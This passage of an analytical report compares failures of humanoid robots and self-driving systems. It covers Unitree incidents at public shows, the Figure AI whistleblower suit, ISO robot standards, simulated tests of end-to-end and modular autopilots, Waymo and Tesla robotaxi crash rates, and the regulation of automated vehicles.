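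The two are hard to separate even in principle, because control affects how much force the leg has to bear. If a robot's center of mass drops by *H* before its feet touch the ground, and its legs then bend to bring it to rest over a distance *s*, the average force on them is:

*F* = *mg*(1 + *H*/*s*)

For a 70-kilogram robot dropping half a meter, the average landing force is about 2,400 newtons if the legs bend by 20 centimeters and about 4,100 newtons if they bend by only 10. A controller that reacts late or holds the knees too stiff can therefore break a leg that would have survived a better landing. Determining whether that happened here would require Unitree's logs and the broken part.

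In its promotional video for the H2-X, Unitree advises people to stay at least 2 to 3 meters away, according to HK01. A robot of this height wouldn't reach someone at that distance if it simply fell over, but it might if it kicked and then fell, and so might a piece of its leg that broke off. Unitree also intends the H2-X for emergency rescue, which would require it to come closer than 2 meters to the person being rescued.

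### What the other videos add

The table lists five more incidents. The first comes from NEWS.ru's *Робот-боец ударил инженера ногой в пах и попал на видео*, the second from Ta Nea, and the rest from Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*.

| Date | Event | Outcome | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A G1 copying a man's movements turned and kicked him | Kick to the groin | Robot was mirroring him in real time |
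| February 2026 | A G1 fell in front of an audience | Man's face bled | Accounts differ |
| March 2026 | A Unitree robot spun toward the audience in Shaanxi, swinging its arms | Boy hit in the face | None given |
| May 2026 | A robot stumbled over a step while dancing in Shenzhen, then fell | No injury mentioned | Step on the stage |
| May 2026 | A robot fell at a sports day in Xinjiang as children ran onto the field, and appeared to keep kicking | Performers backed away | None established |

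The robot may not have malfunctioned when it kicked the man in December. When he doubled over, the robot copied that too, so the kick may have been a copy of his own movement that went toward him because the robot had turned.

The February injury comes closest to a failure caused by training. A social media post quoted by Ta Nea says that the robot kicked the man while trying to get up, and blames a policy trained by reinforcement learning to do whatever it takes to stand. This is plausible, because if the reward depends on getting up quickly and the simulated robot is always alone, it isn't penalized for swinging a leg hard. But Ta Nea itself reports that the robot's limbs hit the man as it fell, which could happen with any training method. The post's explanation can't be confirmed without the robot's logs.

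Nearly all these incidents happened at shows or in front of a camera, and most involved Unitree robots. That probably reflects how often Unitree's robots perform in public, and doesn't establish that they are more dangerous than others. An injury in a closed factory might never appear in a video.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

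In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports Gruendel's claim that he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot and measured blows at 20 times the threshold of pain. Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch gash in its steel door, and that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

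Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

The force measurements, if accurate, show how badly the robot could hurt someone, but not how often it would hit anyone. The alleged refrigerator punch would be more useful for understanding failures, because logs could show whether the upper layer requested the movement or the lower layer produced it by mistake. Landymore's account of the lawsuit doesn't give a cause. Gruendel says he had set up an anonymous survey in which employees could report injuries and near misses. If someone investigated them, such reports could help a humanoid developer find failures, much as records of driver takeovers help car developers.

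### Missing reports and missing hours

Humanoids may have no equivalent of the US crash-reporting rules for automated cars. According to the safety blog Failure First, a company can test a powerful humanoid around its workers without any mandatory reporting unless someone is injured, though a blog is weak evidence on a legal question. General US workplace rules require employers to report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions, whatever machine caused them. They would not require a report if a robot punched a refrigerator without hurting anyone.

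Monitoring projects can use news coverage to fill part of the gap. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) is an entry in one such monitor, with an AI-written summary. Such a record depends on what journalists learn about, so it will tend to omit incidents that nobody filmed.

The number of robots is growing fast. 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи* reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If 40,000 robots each worked one hour a day and injured someone once every 10,000 hours, they would cause four injuries a day. A regulator couldn't tell from a handful of viral videos whether the real figure was higher or lower.

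By the rule of three, one day without an injury across those 40,000 robots would support an upper limit of one injury per 10,000 hours. The main obstacle for cars was the time needed to drive enough miles, whereas for humanoids and injuries of this frequency it is the lack of a shared record of hours worked, injuries and software versions. Different tasks would still need separate counts, since time spent standing in a showroom is poor evidence of how safely a robot lifts boxes beside people.

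Humanoids also lack a benchmark like the human crash rate that Waymo uses. A warehouse could compare a humanoid with human workers, a fixed robot arm or a forklift, and the choice could change whether the robot is judged safe enough.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports Erikk Cass's estimate that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in data infrastructure, meaning the systems that turn unexpected situations and failures into new training. Cass's company, the data firm iMerit, has a commercial interest in this view, and the estimate is his judgment rather than a measurement. The lack of published exposure data is consistent with his estimate, although companies may collect more than they publish.

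### Which standards apply

The current international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218-1:2025, which the International Organization for Standardization published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). It covers safe design, risk reduction, and information for users, and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. A second part covers how companies integrate robots into workplaces. Neither part addresses the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a proposal for a new standard on the website of the British standards body BSI.

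The proposed standard is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026, ISO had begun consultation on a committee draft, stage 30.20 in a process that ends with publication at 60.60. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned second part will cover integration.

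The draft would therefore not cover the kick in Xinjiang or the other injuries at public shows, even if it were already in force. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots in personal and commercial use, and a revised version was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026. It considers physical contact between people and robots, which is closer to what happened at those shows.

Aaron Prather of ASTM, another standards organization, argues that existing standards were written for static, isolated machines and overlook dynamic stability and untrained users. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather suggests starting from how and where people will use the robot. Research is similarly uneven. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which concentrated on physical safety, with less work on standards or cybersecurity.

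China has announced the broadest plans. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry proposed in August 2026 to create at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028. In December the ministry sought comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that each of the nine is due to take 18 months to develop, so they are unlikely to be ready before mid-2028.

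One of the nine provisions would require every robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter, according to 周 and 张 (2026) in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. Such a code could help investigators link an injury to a particular robot and, if the maker keeps good records, to the software it was running. None of the provisions that 周 and 张 list requires anyone to report the injury.

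## Can comparing failures guide the choice of training approach?

Comparing failures can help a developer decide how to test a machine and what to keep it from doing. So far it gives only weak reasons to prefer one training approach to another, because machines that differ in their training usually differ in many other ways too. Even the most direct comparison, which tested eight driving systems in the same kinds of simulated conflict, has this problem.

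### Eight driving systems in simulation

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested four end-to-end research systems in the CARLA simulator: InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive. All four learned by imitation, and LMDrive also contains a pretrained vision-language model. An earlier study ran the same kind of test on four modular systems: Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

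Each test makes the car choose between waiting and going. For example, the car is at a yield sign, another car is approaching on the main road at speed *V*, and a third is standing still beyond the crossing. The researchers first measured how quickly each system accelerates and brakes. If the tested car needs *T* seconds to clear the crossing and then *B* meters to stop, it can go safely only if both of these hold:

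approaching car's distance from the crossing ≥ *VT*

standing car's distance from the crossing ≥ *B*

For InterFuser starting from rest, *VT* was 24 meters. The researchers varied both distances around these limits and ran every case five times. The system under test also drove the approaching car. A safe choice always existed, so the researchers could attribute any crash to that system.

| Situation | End-to-end systems | Modular systems |
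|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait or merge safely; TransFuser and LMDrive sometimes left the road | All could wait or merge safely; none left the road |
| Changing lanes | TransFuser, MILE and LMDrive never did, even with room | Only Autoware was too cautious |
| Yield sign | None waited safely; LMDrive often turned instead of going straight | Three of four could wait safely |
| Traffic light | InterFuser and MILE never waited; TransFuser always did; LMDrive failed throughout | Three of four could both wait and cross safely |

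Li and colleagues conclude that the two groups had similar overall failure rates, though they found more kinds of fault in the end-to-end group. These overall rates mean little, because they depend on which distances the researchers chose to test rather than on how often those distances occur in traffic.

The differences in the table could also be partly due to chance. Three of the eight systems could wait safely at a yield sign, and all three were modular. If three systems were picked at random from the eight, all three would be modular about 7 percent of the time.

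A car that handles a difficult case may still fail an easier one, so passing the hardest tests is not enough to bound its failure rate. All four end-to-end systems failed this way in at least one situation, but Apollo was the only modular system that did. InterFuser, for instance, sometimes crashed after merging with plenty of room ahead, although it had merged safely with less.

The traffic-light tests also missed a basic fault in InterFuser and MILE. The light turned yellow just as the car had to decide whether to stop, so a car that ignored lights altogether could often cross in time. Both systems did well for this reason, but when the researchers tested them with a light that was already red, they drove through it.

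Ordinary simulated routes easily exposed that fault. On the CARLA Leaderboard, a standard set of longer drives, MILE ran up to 1.71 red lights per kilometer. But the Leaderboard recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, TransFuser or LMDrive, although the more focused tests repeatedly produced them. Its scores also count crashes that other vehicles caused, which were 25 of the 104 crashes in normal traffic. TransFuser ranked second overall despite causing the most crashes in normal traffic.

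The end-to-end systems date from 2022 to 2024. Their top speeds were 9 to 15 miles an hour, so the study would miss faults that appear only at higher speeds. The modular group includes CARLA's built-in autopilot, which gets the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator and so can't fail by misreading an image. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen and that some tests miss them, but it can't show how often they happen in current products.

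### Scorecards for choosing an architecture

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives developers twelve yes-or-no questions to help them choose among four options: modular, hybrid, end-to-end with imitation learning, and end-to-end with reinforcement learning. Each yes adds a point to one or more options. For example, needing to trace faults to one component favors a modular system, while often encountering rare situations favors a hybrid.

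Kapse applied the questions to ten published systems and counts the method's recommendation as right for seven. Four of those seven recommendations matched the system's architecture exactly. In the other three cases, the method recommended a hybrid for an end-to-end system, which Kapse counts as partly correct.

The scoring rules make an end-to-end recommendation almost impossible. Each end-to-end option can score at most one point, while a hybrid can score six and a modular stack seven. The method never recommended an end-to-end option for any of the ten systems, although six of them were end-to-end. A more basic problem is that a recommendation counts as right if it matches what the developers built, whether or not that system was safe.

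Kapse's table of the ten systems includes some measurements, such as UniAD's average open-loop error of 1.03 meters, but Kapse warns that they are not comparable across rows. The table's high, medium and low grades for interpretability and readiness for certification are judgments.

Xu and colleagues compare five ways to train an end-to-end system: imitation, reinforcement learning, diffusion policies, multimodal language models and world models. Their table contains ticks, crosses and short phrases, but no measurements. It usefully summarizes each method's expected role, such as imitation for a fast start and reinforcement learning for refinement.

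Some of its entries need qualifying. Only language models get a tick for interpretability, but a model's written explanation may not be the real reason for its path. Language models also get a cross for real-time use, but NVIDIA says its Alpamayo 2 Edge reasoning model runs within a car's computing and time limits.

### Waymo and Tesla robotaxis side by side

Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in roughly 800,000 miles between the launch in June 2025 and mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. Waymo had one crash every 98,000 miles, over more than 127 million miles. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* gives Tesla nearly the same rate, based on an earlier count of nine crashes in about 500,000 miles.

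Because Tesla had only 14 crashes, its true crash rate could have been anywhere from about 10 to 29 per million miles, and Waymo's rate falls just inside that range. Later evidence is less favorable to Tesla, as Motorhead reported in November 2026 that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were increasing faster than its mileage.

Crash rates differ more between counting methods than between the two companies. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, an eighth of the figure above, and 4.06 for human drivers. Comparing Tesla's 17.5 with Waymo's 1.28 would make Tesla look almost 14 times worse. The higher counts include minor bumps, such as a Tesla reversing into a pole, that human drivers often don't report.

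The same mismatch weakens the claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash about four times as often as people. That claim relies on Tesla's estimate that an average driver has one minor crash every 229,000 miles. By that standard, Waymo would be more than twice as dangerous as a human driver, which contradicts the independent study.

Even with identical counting rules, the fleets would differ in much more than training:

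| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis, to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras only |
| Maps and local preparation | Detailed maps of its service areas | Months of labeling video of Austin streets |
| Service area | Several cities | A limited part of Austin |
| Fleet | More than 2,000 vehicles | Fewer than 50 |
| Person in the car | None | Safety monitor |
| Remote staff | Advise the software | Can drive at up to 10 mph |
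| Federal crash reports | Descriptions usually public | Descriptions redacted until May 2026 |

These differences don't all favor the same company. Boshouwers points out in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Tesla's monitors have presumably prevented some crashes. If they prevented half, the software alone would have had about 35 crashes per million miles.

Location may have made Tesla look worse. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that the safety gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix, where Waymo has long operated. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) names Austin as the exception to Waymo's advantage. A fairer comparison would set Tesla's record against Waymo's in Austin alone, on the same streets at the same times of day.

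Late corrections can change the record too. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as causing only property damage, then changed the report in December to include an injury that required hospital treatment.

A company could isolate the effect of training by putting two differently trained policies in identical cars and assigning the cars to trips at random. Suppose one policy has 10 crashes per million miles and the other has 8. The company would need about 35 million miles with each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary statistical test. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so it could finish in roughly four months if it left both policies unchanged and accepted the risk from the worse one. Tesla's robotaxi fleet would need about 50 years at the pace of its first seven months.

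Developers already run smaller experiments of this kind in simulation. NVIDIA's comparison of Alpamayo 2 Edge with and without closed-loop training is better evidence about training than any comparison of Waymo with Tesla, although it can't show what happens on real roads.

### The developers' arguments

Nebot and Berrio Perez argue for end-to-end training, using Tesla as their main example. They say that engineers can't write a rule for every rare situation, and that a network trained as a whole can keep information that a fixed interface would discard. Driver takeovers also supply corrections without anyone labeling every frame. They estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle as Tesla's, so a camera-only system could spread much faster. Wayve, a British company whose researchers built MILE, similarly argues that one learned driving model can adapt to many cities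 and types of car.

The argument about interfaces is sound in principle, and Uber's crash in Tempe shows the harm a badly designed interface can do. But the cost argument is about sensors, not training. InterFuser and TransFuser are end-to-end systems that use lidar, and a modular stack can run on cameras alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez also describe Tesla's early performance in Austin as strong, which is hard to reconcile with 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, even if many were minor.

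The claim about new cities would be easy to test. A company could publish its rates of crashes and takeovers during its first weeks in a city, before any training on local roads. Tesla's launch in Austin wasn't such a test, because it came after the local labeling.

Mobileye makes the best theoretical case for structured systems, with its following-distance proof and its plan to test independent sensing systems separately. Waymo, whose system has readable outputs and a separate validation layer, relies more on its crash record.

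Mobileye's case depends on its assumptions, including that the sensing systems fail independently. Waymo's record supports its combination of lidar, maps, remote staff and careful expansion, but it can't show how much the modular structure contributed. Kapse also says modular systems let a developer replace one perception model without retesting everything else. Relying on this is risky, because Waymo had to issue a recall after a change to prediction made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

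Most companies now combine learned and structured parts, but the choice of training approach may still matter because combined systems can still fail. InterFuser, for example, adds a safety module to a trained network to adjust the car's speed and avoid nearby vehicles and obstacles. It had the highest Leaderboard score of the four end-to-end systems, but it still ran red lights and crashed while merging.

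The term "hybrid" is also imprecise. Kapse lists TransFuser as end-to-end, then calls it close to a hybrid when explaining a partial match. A developer building a hybrid still has to decide which outputs engineers can read, which parts to train together, and whether the safety checker has its own sensors. The last decision could greatly change how the system fails in fog.

### Choosing for a shuttle and a household robot

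For example, a shuttle carrying hospital visitors around a fixed loop at 12 miles an hour can stop within about 7.5 meters if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s². Stopping is usually safe, although a sudden stop could throw a standing passenger to the floor. The entries in this table and the next are inferences from how each approach works.

| Approach for the shuttle | Likely to surface | May stay hidden | Hard to limit |
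|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Leaving the usual line at a bend | Bad recovery after stopping halfway across a junction | Failures to start again |
| Modular stack | Which stage missed a pedestrian | A parking attendant's gesture that no message can carry | Several modules failing together |
| Simulation | Late braking for people who step out anywhere on the loop | Trouble with a hose across the road that nobody modeled | Crashes per real loop |
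| Remote human control | Blocked stops that prompt a request | Confident mistakes without a request | Failures without remote staff |
| Foundation-model pretraining | Misread objects in recorded images | A correct label with a bad path | Failures with objects that are new to the model |

On Kapse's twelve questions, a modular stack scores four points and a hybrid three if the answer is yes for fault tracing, a structured route, crowds of pedestrians, an available simulator, commercial service, separate updates and a team with mixed skills. If unusual situations are also common at the hospital, the two options tie. None of the questions covers whether the machine can stop safely, which matters more here than a one-point lead.

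A modular stack, or a jointly trained system with readable outputs, is a sensible choice for this shuttle. The route has a short list of junctions, so engineers can design the messages between modules around them and test each junction in the simulator. An independent distance checker can usually fall back on stopping the shuttle. The operator can also learn a lot from service. At 100 loops a day, a year without an injury would put the upper limit on the injury rate at about one in 12,000 loops, if the software and conditions stayed the same.

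A household humanoid that loads dishwashers and carries laundry is a much harder case because it meets objects the developer never listed and may fall if it stops suddenly.

| Approach for the humanoid | Likely to surface | May stay hidden | Hard to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Missed grasps in familiar chores | What happens after a plate slips, if staff discard failed recordings | Harm that follows a first mistake |
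| Modular stack | Whether vision or arm planning failed | A load that upsets the balance controller | Faults in how arms and legs work together |
| Simulation | Falls on modeled floors | Tripping on a loose rug or a pet | Falls per hour in real homes |
| Remote human control | Chores the software can't do | Near misses that the operator prevents | Injuries without an operator |
| Foundation-model pretraining | Confusion about objects in a test kitchen | Spills during chores that count as successes | Harm from untested objects |

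No single training approach is enough for a home robot. Hand-written modules can't describe every object in a home, so the robot needs pretraining to recognize things and demonstrations to learn how to handle them. Simulation is the safest place for it to practice balance. Comparing failures is more useful for deciding what the first version shouldn't do, such as carry boiling water or work near small children, than for choosing a training approach. A wheeled base would remove most of the risk of falling, which no change of training method is likely to do.

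Testing has to cover many homes as well as many hours. Suppose the robot works for 20 hours in each of 50 homes, or 1,000 hours in total, without hurting anyone. A dangerous fault may still depend on the home. For example, the cameras may miss a glass door. For faults of that kind, the test counts as only 50 trials, and up to 5.8 percent of homes could still have one. If the company sold 10,000 robots, that would be as many as 580 homes.

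### What regulators require

Rules for automated driving in Europe, Britain and the United States concentrate on how the vehicle behaves and what evidence the maker has, and generally don't prescribe a training method or architecture. For example, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets requirements for things like following distance but leaves the software design to the maker.

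The broader global regulation that UN working groups drafted requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also requires a safety management system and monitoring after the vehicle enters service. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, the basis for Tesla's dossier, lets a maker seek approval for technology that existing rules don't fit if the maker shows at least equivalent safety.

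Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Developers can try to meet that standard with either a modular stack or an end-to-end network.

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't specify how driving software should work. NHTSA mostly acts after problems appear, through investigations and recalls. California's freeway ban on Waymo was likewise a response to how the cars behaved in construction zones. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, describes what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover without requiring a particular design.

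Rules like these can still favor readable systems indirectly. Kapse counts a legal need to trace decisions in favor of modular and hybrid designs, citing ISO 26262 as an example. That standard covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and doesn't require a car to make decisions through separate modules. But when NHTSA investigated Tesla's red-light incidents, it asked what the system had detected and what it planned to do. A network that outputs only steering and braking provides no direct record of what it detected. A developer can train it to output the color of the light as well, but would then have to show that this output matches what the network used to decide.
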